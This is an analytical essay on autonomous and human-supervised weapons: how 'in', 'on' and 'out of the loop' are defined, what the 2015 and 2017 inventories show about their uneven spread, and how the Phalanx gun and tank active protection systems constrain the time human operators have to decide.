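# Why fully autonomous weapons and human-on-the-loop systems have spread unevenly, and what they do to the work of human operators

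## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some are guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop the guns from firing. Others are small aircraft that fly over an area for hours until they detect an enemy radar, then dive into it, and nobody can call them back.

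Officials, lawyers and campaigners usually sort such weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each target or attack. With a human on the loop (also called human-supervised), the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop (also called fully autonomous), the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself and no person can intervene after activation. The vocabulary is older than the debate about weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without; the term "on the loop" came later.

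Human-supervised weapons have spread much more widely than fully autonomous ones. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) found at least 30 countries that had human-supervised defensive weapons in service or in development. They found only one operational loitering munition (a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it) that searched for targets on its own, the Israeli Harpy. A lack of sophisticated software does not explain the gap, since they say the sensor and algorithm in a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than those in an ordinary guided missile. The effects of these weapons on their operators have been harder to establish than their spread. Nobody can yet say with confidence what operators of either kind continue to notice, or whether someone with the power to stop an attack is in a position to use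 it.

### The steps of an attack

An attack is a series of tasks, and a machine can perform some of them while a person performs the rest. Scharre and Horowitz list about ten, from acquiring and tracking a target to timing the detonation. This section needs only six: detect, identify, select, decide to fire, guide and strike. Suppose a missile is flying towards a warship that carries a radar and interceptor missiles.

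| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an approaching object | Radar | Radar | Radar |
| Identify it as a hostile missile | Software proposes, officer checks | Software | Software |
| Select it as the target | Officer | Software | Software |
| Decide to fire | Officer gives the order | Software fires when preset criteria are met, unless the officer halts it | Software fires when preset criteria are met |
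| Guide the interceptor | Interceptor's seeker | Interceptor's seeker | Interceptor's seeker |
| Strike | Interceptor's fuse | Interceptor's fuse | Interceptor's fuse |

Machines do the detecting, guiding and striking in every column. Only the middle of the chain differs, and the largest difference is in what happens when the officer does nothing. The ship holds its fire if the officer is in the loop but shoots if the officer is on the loop. A tired or confused officer in the loop may therefore fail to defend the ship, while one on the loop may let it shoot down a friendly aircraft.

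A person can be in the loop without seeing the target. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies on what a computer reports from radar, along with altitude, speed and the signals that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves. The pilot chooses the target, but almost everything the pilot knows about it comes through a machine.

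The last column is a little artificial for a warship, because the crew is on board with the weapon and can usually get to the hardware and shut it off. Scharre and Horowitz count this physical access among the things that make supervised defensive weapons different. Weapons that are really out of the loop tend to be ones that travel away from their operators.

### Three meanings of "autonomy"

People who argue about autonomous weapons often use the word "autonomous" in different senses. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three and argue that they vary independently.

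So far, "autonomy" has referred to the relationship between a person and a machine, that is, whether the machine waits for the person, works under the person's supervision, or works alone. The word can also refer to the machine's complexity. In this sense, people tend to call a toaster or a tripwire "automatic", a programmable thermostat "automated", and a robot that taught itself to walk "autonomous", with no clear boundary between the labels. A third sense concerns the function that a machine performs without help. A self-driving car may steer itself while the passenger picks the destination, so calling the car autonomous means little unless one specifies that the function is steering.

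A landmine shows why a weapon's complexity, its function and its relationship to a person have to be considered separately. It is about as simple as a weapon can be. Someone steps on it, a switch closes and the charge explodes. Nobody approves the explosion or can stop it, so the human is out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a toaster also runs on a simple mechanical switch with the human out of the loop. The mine is more worrying because of its function, not its complexity or its relationship to a person. The fighter pilot's radar and missile are the opposite case, since they are extremely complex but have a human in the loop.

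Some officials have nonetheless defined autonomy by complexity. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University. No landmine, ship's gun or Harpy meets that standard. A government that used this definition could oppose autonomous weapons in principle and still buy nearly any weapon on the market.

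### How two definitions sort the same weapons

The American and Red Cross definitions both depend on what a person does, not on complexity. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. American policy classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" instead if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

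The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words but adds how an attack is triggered. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, information from its sensors triggers the attack based on a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck" (ICRC, 2026).

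| Weapon | Place of the human | US definition | Red Cross definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a target the pilot chose | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, if it only locks on to a pre-defined target |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, crew watching | On the loop | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Loitering munition searching for any enemy radar | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Autonomous |
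| Landmine | Out of the loop | Outside the directive | Autonomous, though "unsophisticated" |

So under both definitions, "autonomous" is a broader term than "out of the loop". A report that a navy has autonomous weapons may refer only to a supervised gun of a kind that has been at sea since 1980.

Mines are the obvious point of disagreement. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reproduces the directive's list of exclusions, which includes mines. Scharre and Horowitz had earlier argued for leaving mines out of the discussion because a mine stays where someone put it, so the people who laid it know where it will explode even if they don't know who will set it off. That reasoning doesn't apply to the encapsulated torpedo mine, a sea mine that releases a torpedo to chase a passing ship, and they class it with loitering munitions.

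The ICRC and Scharre and Horowitz disagree about whether sensor-fused munitions, which scatter smaller charges that each home in on a vehicle, are autonomous. The ICRC says they are, because sensors and a target profile determine which vehicle gets hit. Scharre and Horowitz say they are not, because the weapon cannot search for targets and is useless unless the crew already knows which group of tanks it is attacking. Much depends on the meaning of "specific target groups". The phrase surely covers a column of tanks on one road but not all the tanks in a district, and many cases fall between the two.

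The same difficulty affects the line between homing missiles and loitering munitions, which both steer themselves to a target by its signature. Scharre and Horowitz draw the line by time and area. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours looking for a radar. The American HARM missile also attacks radars, but it covers its 90 kilometres in about four and a half minutes. A crew that fires a HARM without a particular radar in mind has wasted it. (The name "loitering munition" doesn't settle the matter. As CFR's *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes, one that merely waits for a good moment to hit a target a person has already picked is not autonomous under the American test.)

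This works well for the HARM and the Harpy, but less well for an air-to-air missile that Horowitz (2025) imagines in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The missile flies into an area without communications, turns on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm and attacks, and the operator cannot overrule it. Horowitz treats it as today's missile with a smarter seeker. But whether the operator has chosen a specific aircraft or only a type of aircraft depends on how much sky the missile can search. Gubrud (2015), a critic of the American policy, objected that the semi-autonomous class lets weapons designed to kill people go ahead without the certification that autonomous weapons need. His objection is strongest in borderline cases like this one.

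The ICRC definition excludes software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that targeting software should itself count as a weapon system once it can select and engage targets without an operator, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike. This would shift attention from the munition to the command post, where one program might direct hundreds of munitions. The proposal followed a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the directive.

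### The case against "loop" language

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, now wants to drop the loop terms because they suggest that a person normally watches over each attack as it unfolds. Most ordinary weapons have never worked that way. Nobody can recall a shell or many guided missiles after firing them. In his view, the human contribution comes earlier, when a commander authorises force and an operator launches the weapon, and it should be called "human judgment". The directive requires "appropriate levels" of that judgment and does not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

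DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, complains instead that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a set distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli's notes include two authorities who take opposite positions. James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop, because humans write the code and choose to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The terms also set no minimum for what the person must contribute. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as fully in the loop as someone who understands the data and weighs whether to fire.

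The two critics disagree on the replacement. DiNapoli wants "meaningful human control" as the standard for targeting. Horowitz rejects that phrase because it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet.

Both have shown that the terms are a poor measure of how much human thought goes into an attack. But the terms do indicate whether anyone can stop the weapon after it starts, which "human judgment" does not. Horowitz sees judgment both in a sailor switching a ship's gun to automatic and in a pilot firing a missile that nobody can recall. If the target turns out to be an airliner, only the sailor can still intervene. The directive avoids the word "loop" but relies on this difference. Scharre's notes explain that supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against missiles skip a senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The word also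 remains in official use. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, quotes American targeting doctrine of April 2026 that describes current systems as "human in the loop" and foresees ones in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor.

Scharre and Horowitz concede that a defensive engagement may be over before a supervisor with the power to stop it can react, in which case the supervisor can prevent only the next wrong shot. Human Rights Watch, whose 2012 definitions of the three terms are still widely used, went further and argued that a weapon under very limited supervision is effectively out of the loop. The safest reading of "on the loop" is that someone has the means to stop a mistake from continuing, but may not notice it in time.

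### One weapon, several modes

A single weapon can move between these categories when its operator switches modes. The US Navy's Phalanx gun is normally under direct human control, Horowitz writes, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, makes the same point about the C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, he notes that it can run with a human in, on or out of the loop as the operator prefers, and so fits several of the American categories at once.

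The change can also happen without anyone choosing it. An operator who supervises a distant weapon by radio is on the loop only while the radio works. If the enemy jams the link and the weapon keeps selecting targets, the operator is out of the loop, even though the weapon's hardware and software have not changed. The Department of Defense anticipated a version of this in its original 2012 directive, which barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets when communications fail.

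Classifying a weapon requires knowing both what its design allows and how its crew is using it at the time. An inventory of weapon types can show only what the design allows.

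## What surveys of existing weapons show about their spread

Two inventories that researchers compiled from public sources, one from 2015 and one from 2017, are the usual starting points for finding out how far autonomous weapons have spread. Both show the same wide gap between supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Subtracting the earlier inventory from the later one gives an absurd estimate of how fast the weapons are spreading, for reasons that also affect newer figures.

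### The 2015 list

The figure of at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons is based on an appendix in which Scharre and Horowitz describe 16 such weapons. Six defend ships or territory against aircraft and missiles. The other ten are active protection systems, which are mounted on tanks or other vehicles and destroy incoming rockets just before they hit. For each weapon, the appendix lists the maker, the year of introduction and the countries that operate it, citing manufacturers' websites, US Navy fact sheets and the trade press. Scharre and Horowitz call these "selected examples", so they did not claim that the list was complete.

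The total of 30 countries could be too low or too high. The appendix attributes the Phalanx gun to 25 navies but names only 16, and any of the other nine that is missing from the rest of the list would raise the total. The total also includes countries whose weapons are still in development. South Africa seems to be counted because of the LEDS-150, a vehicle protection system due in 2015, for which the appendix lists two interested countries and no operator.

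Besides the Harpy, Scharre and Horowitz found only one weapon in service that attacks with the human out of the loop, the PMK-2, an encapsulated torpedo mine that Russia and China have. A footnote adds a South Korean sentry gun as a doubtful case, because published accounts disagreed about whether it could fire without an operator's approval. If it could, it was an exception to Scharre and Horowitz's finding that supervised weapons attack objects and not people.

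### The 2017 dataset

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) conducted a much broader survey at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), published as *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They searched twelve countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel, for military systems that perform some function by themselves. They included unarmed systems and functions as harmless as navigation. By April 2017 they had found 381 systems, of which 195 were unarmed, 175 were armed and 11 were unclear. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of the results. The sources ranged from industry guides and interviews to press releases and YouTube videos.

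So 381 is not a count of autonomous weapons. Software helps with targeting in 154 of the systems, but "helping" covers several arrangements.

| What the system can do | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Find and rank targets for a person who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Find targets for a person; unclear whether it can also attack unaided | 31 |
| Attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
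| Find targets for other forces, with no known weapon of its own | 24 |

The number of weapons that can attack without human help could be anywhere from 49 to 80, because open sources did not show whether the target-recognition software in 31 systems, mostly air defences, was connected to an automatic trigger.

The appendix also makes it possible to sort the 49 by type and to set aside models that no armed force was using.

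| Type of weapon | Able to attack unaided | In service by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence | 19 | 17 |
| Active protection for vehicles | 17 | 7 |
| Sentry guns | 3 | 2 |
| Loitering munitions | 9 | 4 |
| Combat drones | 1 | 0 |
| Guided munitions | Not counted | Not counted |
| Total | 49 | 30 |

(The last figure matches the 30 countries of the 2015 list by coincidence.) Five of the nine loitering munitions were cancelled projects. Six of the active protection systems had completed development, but no army had formally acquired them. The combat drone was the Taranis, a British aircraft still in development. Thirty-six of the 49 are designed to shoot at aircraft, or at missiles and rockets in flight.

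Even 49 may be slightly too high. The appendix lists all three sentry guns as able to engage targets autonomously, but according to the main text, two of them only alert an operator, who then decides whether to fire.

The omission of guided munitions matters more. Boulanin and Verbruggen left them out because mapping them would have required a separate study. They also doubted whether most of these weapons belonged in the dataset, since a person normally assigns the target in advance. But they describe one exception already in service, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile. Its crew can either guide it with a laser or send it to an area to look for armoured vehicles and pick its own target. When it picks its own target, the human is as much out of the loop as with the Harpy, yet the missile is not among the 49 systems.

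### A stock is not a rate

An inventory shows how many weapon models exist, or how many countries own one, on a given date. To measure how fast these weapons spread, researchers need at least two counts made under the same rules, or a record of when each country received its weapons.

The earlier figure was at least 30 countries, while Boulanin and Verbruggen found at least 89 with "automatic" air defences. Most of the gap probably comes from the inventories' different definitions. The later count includes older missile batteries such as the Soviet S-75 Dvina, which dates from 1957, and the map that goes with it also covers "semi-automatic" systems. Probably few of the extra 59 countries bought their first such weapon between 2015 and 2017.

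Comparing the lists weapon by weapon reveals little about their spread. The Phalanx has 25 navies in the 2015 list and 22 users in the 2017 list, a difference that could be misread as three countries giving it up. The 2015 list gives 2002 as the year the Patriot, an American missile-defence system, entered service, while the 2017 list gives 1984.

The 2015 list and the 2017 dataset are more comparable on loitering munitions. The 2015 list had one model in service that searched for its own targets, and the 2017 dataset had four, all Israeli. Two of the three additions, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, were new, since they date from 2016. The third, the Harop, dates from 2005, but it can also run with a person approving the strike, which may be why Scharre and Horowitz did not count it.

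Neither inventory gives a rate of spread, but the 2017 appendix comes closest by listing introduction dates for air defences. Of the 17 models with a date, eight were introduced between 1976 and 1989, none in the 1990s, five in the 2000s and four between 2011 and 2014. That looks more like slow replacement than a surge. But the appendix gives only one date per model. It dates the Phalanx to 1980 and doesn't show when later buyers acquired it, although 22 countries had it by 2017.

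The totals also don't reflect how many weapons anyone has. US special operations forces bought 1,000 Switchblade 300s, a small loitering munition, between 2012 and 2020 and launched up to 400 of them in Afghanistan, according to European Security & Defence's *Loitering munitions production scaling kicks into higher gear* (2025). Conventional forces deployed thousands more. The 2017 dataset excludes the Switchblade because it can fly for only about ten minutes, and the dataset includes only loitering munitions that can fly for more than half an hour.

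Armed forces also rarely publish which mode a weapon is in. Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little information to compare different countries' rules for letting their air defences fire. They report that Azerbaijan hit six Armenian military targets with the Harop in April 2016, apparently with a person in the loop each time. Those strikes would not count as autonomous attacks, even though the Harop belongs on a list of weapons that can attack alone.

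Much of the evidence about what weapons can do also comes from the companies that sell them. Kongsberg, a Norwegian manufacturer, says the probability of its anti-ship missile attacking a civilian ship by mistake is close to zero. Boulanin and Verbruggen report this claim but cannot verify it. A company may have reason to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and human control to critics, so it is hard to know in which direction to correct its claims.

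### One set of weapons, two totals

The effect of definitions is easiest to see when different ones are applied to the same weapons. The ten weapons below are invented, but each resembles a real type. Under the broad definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself in at least one mode. Under the narrow definition, it is autonomous only if none of its modes allows anyone to intervene after activation.

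| Invented weapon | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun with an automatic mode | Yes | No |
| Gun that shoots down mortar rounds over a base | Yes | No |
| Long-range air defence battery with an automatic mode | Yes | No |
| Active protection system on a crewed tank | Yes | No |
| Sentry gun whose owner always requires approval to fire | Yes | No |
| Loitering munition that can ask for approval or attack alone | Yes | No |
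| Loitering munition that hunts radars with no radio link | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that searches an area for one type of ship, with no radio link | Yes | Yes |
| Missile fired at an aircraft the pilot chose | No | No |
| Small drone that a soldier steers into a target | No | No |
| **Total** | **8** | **2** |

One researcher could correctly report eight autonomous weapons using a broad definition, while another could correctly report two using a narrow one. If the manufacturer of the small drone then released a software update that let the drone pick out and attack vehicles, the broad total would rise to nine, even though no factory had built anything new. If a navy fitted the ship's gun to fifty more vessels, neither total would change, because both count types of weapon rather than individual units.

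Real definitions leave more room for disagreement than these two. Heather Roff compiled a dataset of autonomous weapons at Arizona State University in 2016. She complained to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons, that nobody knows what "select" means in the American definition. "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked. Many ordinary homing missiles qualify if detecting a target is enough, but most of them don't if the weapon has to choose among several possible targets.

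### What newer figures count

Some recent sources track change over time, but for other weapons. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Since the beginning of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed MALE drones from Turkey, and eight that already had some have bought Turkish ones too. People fly these aircraft remotely and decide when to fire, so the figures measure the spread of remotely controlled weapons. They also show a weakness in the 2017 dataset, because Turkey, now the main exporter of such drones, was not among the twelve countries that Boulanin and Verbruggen searched.

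*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes ten weapons chosen to show a variety of capabilities, environments and countries of origin. The cover of the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) pictures six systems from the United States, Israel, China and South Korea, with images from the website Autonomous Weapons Watch. Such selections are decent evidence that several countries are making many different systems, but they can't show how many exist in total because the editors chose how many examples to include.

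SIPRI (2026) makes the broadest recent statement. Its yearbook lists autonomous weapon systems among the technologies that armed forces now routinely use in conflicts, alongside AI-assisted targeting and drone swarms. How much this shows about their spread depends on the definition. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which SIPRI published in September 2025, uses a definition that covers even supervised ship's guns. If the yearbook uses that definition too, its statement would be true whether only air defences fired automatically or both sides sent out weapons that nobody could recall. The 2025 report also finds that states still disagree on definitions after more than a decade of talks, so governments have no agreed category to report on.

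### Explanations for the uneven spread

None of these sources reliably shows how fast the weapons have spread, but the 2017 dataset contains an imbalance that needs explaining. Many of the weapons that can attack unaided shoot at targets in the air, while few search for targets on the ground. Boulanin and Verbruggen group the obstacles to wider use as technological, institutional, legal, normative and economic.

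In 2017, the main technological obstacle was recognising targets. Targeting software compared sensor readings with a library of stored signatures, as it had since the 1970s. It could recognise a tank by its shape and height or a missile by its speed, but false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Developers lacked the data to train anything better, partly because militaries classified it, and machine learning for targeting was still experimental. This part of the analysis is the most out of date, since SIPRI now describes AI-assisted targeting as routine.

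Testing may be the more lasting technical problem. The more situations a weapon can respond to, the more combinations of events its testers have to consider, until they cannot check them all. If the weapon keeps learning in service, they have to start again after each change. The US Air Force's chief scientist concluded in 2010 that engineers could build highly autonomous systems but lacked the methods to certify them. But certification is not an absolute barrier, since the Air Force deployed the Predator drone even though it had failed its operational tests.

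The legal obstacle comes from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Boulanin and Verbruggen judged that software could not make these assessments and might never be able to. They thought a weapon could lawfully attack without direct human supervision only in limited circumstances, typically against predetermined types of target in places with little clutter and few civilians.

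This makes the legal and technological explanations hard to separate. Recognition software works relatively well in the sky around a warship, which also contains few civilians (though airliners do fly through it). Both explanations therefore predict roughly the inventory that Boulanin and Verbruggen found. Separating them would require a case in which the software became good enough while the legal difficulty remained.

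Armed forces may also not want the weapons. Michel Goya, a historian and former French colonel, told Boulanin and Verbruggen that every change in a military is a risk, because a new technology may fail at first and people need time to learn it. Professional pride also matters. In one survey of US Air Force pilots, a third said they would rather leave the service than fly a remotely piloted aircraft. Branches of the same military can also disagree, as when the US Navy was enthusiastic about drone swarms and the Air Force was sceptical. Both answer to the same government and the same law, so the difference must come from the services themselves, whether from their culture or the kind of fighting they expect to do.

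Boulanin and Verbruggen use "normative obstacles" to mean public and professional opposition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 61 organisations, had helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda of formal talks between governments. The evidence on public opinion was weaker. A 2015 poll found that 67% of respondents wanted a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, but it reached only 1,002 people in 49 countries, or about 20 per country. An American survey by Horowitz found that support for the weapons rose when respondents heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them, or that using them would reduce the risk to American forces. If that holds generally, this obstacle should shrink in wartime, when both conditions are likely to apply.

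Cost is one economic obstacle. Autonomy may save money on operators, but spending on engineers, training, maintenance and tests can cancel out the savings. Defence ministries also buy vehicles and aircraft over decades, and the software can be obsolete by the time they arrive. Spending on existing equipment leaves less money for new designs. In 2016 the US Navy, citing its budget, gave up its plan for a carrier-based combat drone and put the money into more crewed fighters. A sceptic might suspect that pilots' preferences also influenced the decision.

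According to Horowitz's more general adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise itself to use it. High costs restrict an innovation to rich countries, and the need for new training, new units or a new idea of what the job is can hold back even those. Ben FitzGerald and Kelley Sayler, two defence industry analysts quoted by Boulanin and Verbruggen, make much the same argument. Boulanin and Verbruggen apply it to unmanned weapons in general. They expect large stealth drones to remain limited to a few states, while nearly anyone, including a lone terrorist, could adopt small drones made from civilian parts.

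Adoption-capacity theory fits supervised guns fairly well. They are expensive, but a navy can add one to a ship without changing much about how the crew is organised. The theory is a poorer fit for loitering munitions that search for their own targets. Germany, Britain and the United States had the money and expertise to develop such weapons, but all three cancelled their programmes. Cost, technical difficulty and controversy over letting a machine choose the target each played some part. The theory could explain those cancellations only if giving up control over individual targets counted as a very large organisational change, and even then that explanation would be hard to distinguish from a moral or legal objection.

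What would speed up adoption depends on which explanation is right. Better software should be enough if recognition is the bottleneck, while cheap civilian parts should matter more if the bottleneck is cost. Boulanin and Verbruggen expected militaries to add autonomy slowly and in small steps unless a drastic change in global security and a major war between modern militaries hurried them. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began little more than four years after they wrote this.

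## Defensive guns for ships and vehicles, and sentry guns in Korea

The US Navy's Phalanx and a South Korean sentry gun called the Super aEgis II are both rapid-firing guns on motorised mounts, with sensors that find targets and software that aims. Both can fire without a person's approval. Navies let the Phalanx do so, but the maker of the Super aEgis II has said that all its customers make it wait for approval. The most obvious possible reason for the customers' caution is that the sentry gun shoots at people, while the Phalanx shoots at missiles. The guns also differ in how much time they have to respond and in how easily software can recognise their targets, and either difference could explain the caution instead.

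### How the Phalanx decides to fire

Navies became interested in such guns after October 1967, when missiles from Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat. According to NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, fleets had until then worried mainly about crewed aircraft and had no defence against a small missile flying low and fast. The Phalanx is the last layer of the defences that followed, and it fires at missiles that get past the other layers.

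Once the crew has loaded the gun and put it in automatic mode, an attack goes like this:

1. A search radar, turning 90 times a minute, picks up an object about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away, and the software starts to track it.
2. The software applies three tests. Is the object getting closer? Could it hit the ship, given its heading? Is its speed between a preset minimum and maximum? The software ignores objects that fail and ranks the rest by urgency.
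3. At about 5 miles, a second radar locks on to the most urgent target.
4. At about 2 miles, the gun opens fire at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The radar follows both the missile and the stream of bullets, and the software adjusts the gun until they meet.
5. The gun stops when the target vanishes from the radar, or when its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The software then moves on to the next target, and can handle up to six.

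None of the three tests identifies the object. A friendly jet flying towards the ship at a suitable speed could pass them all, and the Phalanx does not read the identification signals that friendly aircraft send. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that missile-defence systems often read these signals, and that crews generally update air defences with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. The signals can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, because one that sends none may be hostile or may just have a broken transmitter.

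The crew makes its most important choices before any missile appears, when it sets the gun to standby, manual or automatic mode and can change the speed limits. In manual mode, the software recommends firing and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the gun fires without a command, and the operator can break off the attack. The current version, the Block 1B, also has a thermal camera. RTX's *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, describes the Block 1B's control stations as a way to identify targets by eye before engaging them.

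NavWeaps describes an accident or failure in each mode. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was in standby. During an Iraqi missile attack in 1991, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy. Four rounds hit the Missouri but hurt nobody. In 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 jet that was towing a practice target. The ship's Phalanx was in manual mode, and the gunnery officer gave the firing order too early. Both of the jet's crew members ejected. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts that people first blamed a mechanical failure in the gun, before investigators found human error.

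Three incidents are too few to show which mode is safest. But the worst happened because the gun did nothing, and requiring a person to approve firing did not protect the A-6.

### Active protection for tanks

An active protection system does much the same job for a tank, but over a much shorter distance. Sensors, typically a radar, detect an approaching rocket or missile, and software calculates its speed and path to determine whether it is a threat. If it is, the system fires a countermeasure, usually a small rocket or something like a shotgun blast, to destroy the projectile or spoil its angle of impact. The Israeli Trophy also calculates where the shot came from, so the crew knows where to look for the shooter.

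Boulanin and Verbruggen write that this all has to happen too fast for a person to authorise or even supervise. They cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile came from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, 10 metres would be enough. (The first figure must include more than the reaction time, since a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers only 90 metres in 300 milliseconds. It may allow for a faster missile, or for the time the countermeasure takes to get there.)

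The crew can therefore decide whether Trophy is on, and can shut it down if something goes wrong, but cannot choose which rockets it stops. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts itself down if the vehicle loses contact with its remote operator. This protects bystanders from a weapon that nobody can switch off, but leaves the vehicle exposed.

### How much time a person has

The time available to respond to a threat is its distance divided by its speed. Suppose a missile flies straight at a ship at a constant 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. If it skims 3 metres above the waves, the curve of the Earth hides it from a radar 10 metres above the water until it is about 20 kilometres away, which leaves about 67 seconds. If the radar doesn't detect it until it is 2 kilometres away, under 7 seconds are left. A rocket fired at a tank from 100 metres away at the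 same speed arrives in a third of a second.

The crew cannot use all of this time. The Phalanx opens fire at about 2 miles, or 3.7 kilometres if these are nautical miles, when the missile is 12 seconds away. Suppose also, for illustration, that an officer needs 10 seconds to check a target and approve the shot, and that someone already watching the screen needs 3 seconds to halt an attack. A tired or distracted officer would be slower.

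| Threat first seen at | Seconds until impact | Seconds until the gun should fire | Time to approve? | Time to veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 67 | 54 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 km | 33 | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 km | 17 | 4 | No | Barely |
| 2 km | 7 | 0 | No | Only by cutting the burst short |
| 100 m (rocket fired at a tank) | 0.3 | 0 | No | No |

Requiring an officer to approve each shot can be practical on most days but impossible during the most serious attacks. An officer has plenty of time to approve one shot at a missile seen at 20 kilometres. If six missiles arrive together, approving the shots one at a time would take 60 seconds, and only 54 seconds are available. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the same reason for the automatic modes of larger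 air defences.

The table also overstates how useful the veto is, because it counts only the time needed to press a button. To use a veto well, the officer needs a reason to think the software is wrong, usually from a source other than the radar track that misled it. A camera helps if the object is close enough to see and the weather is clear. Otherwise, an officer with 4 seconds can do little more than decide by how much they trust the gun in general. The officer is formally on the loop, but has already made nearly all of the useful decisions by choosing the mode.

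Delays of this length do occur in combat. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx in the Red Sea against an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) quotes an official who would not say why the ship had not used a longer-range weapon. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the interception about 1.6 kilometres from the ship and the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the missile was about 5 seconds away.

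Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that time pressure turns supervision into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time, almost exactly the maximum effective range that NavWeaps gives for the Phalanx's ammunition. This may be why the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems. The exemption makes sense, but it means the rule would not help the supervisors who have the least time to decide.

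### Why navies and armies accepted them

*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes these guns as designed to respond faster than a person can. That speed explains why a defender would want an automatic gun. It does not explain why dozens of countries felt able to buy one, because a gun that shot at anyone who moved could be just as fast, and few armies would want that.

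The target matters partly because a missile has nobody on board, so destroying one kills no one unless debris or stray bullets do. A missile's behaviour also reveals its purpose. An object that flies straight at a warship at 300 metres per second is almost certainly a weapon or an aircraft, and software can measure speed and heading without understanding what the object is. This is why automatic air defence could be developed so early. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace it to the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War, and say that the operating principle has not changed since.

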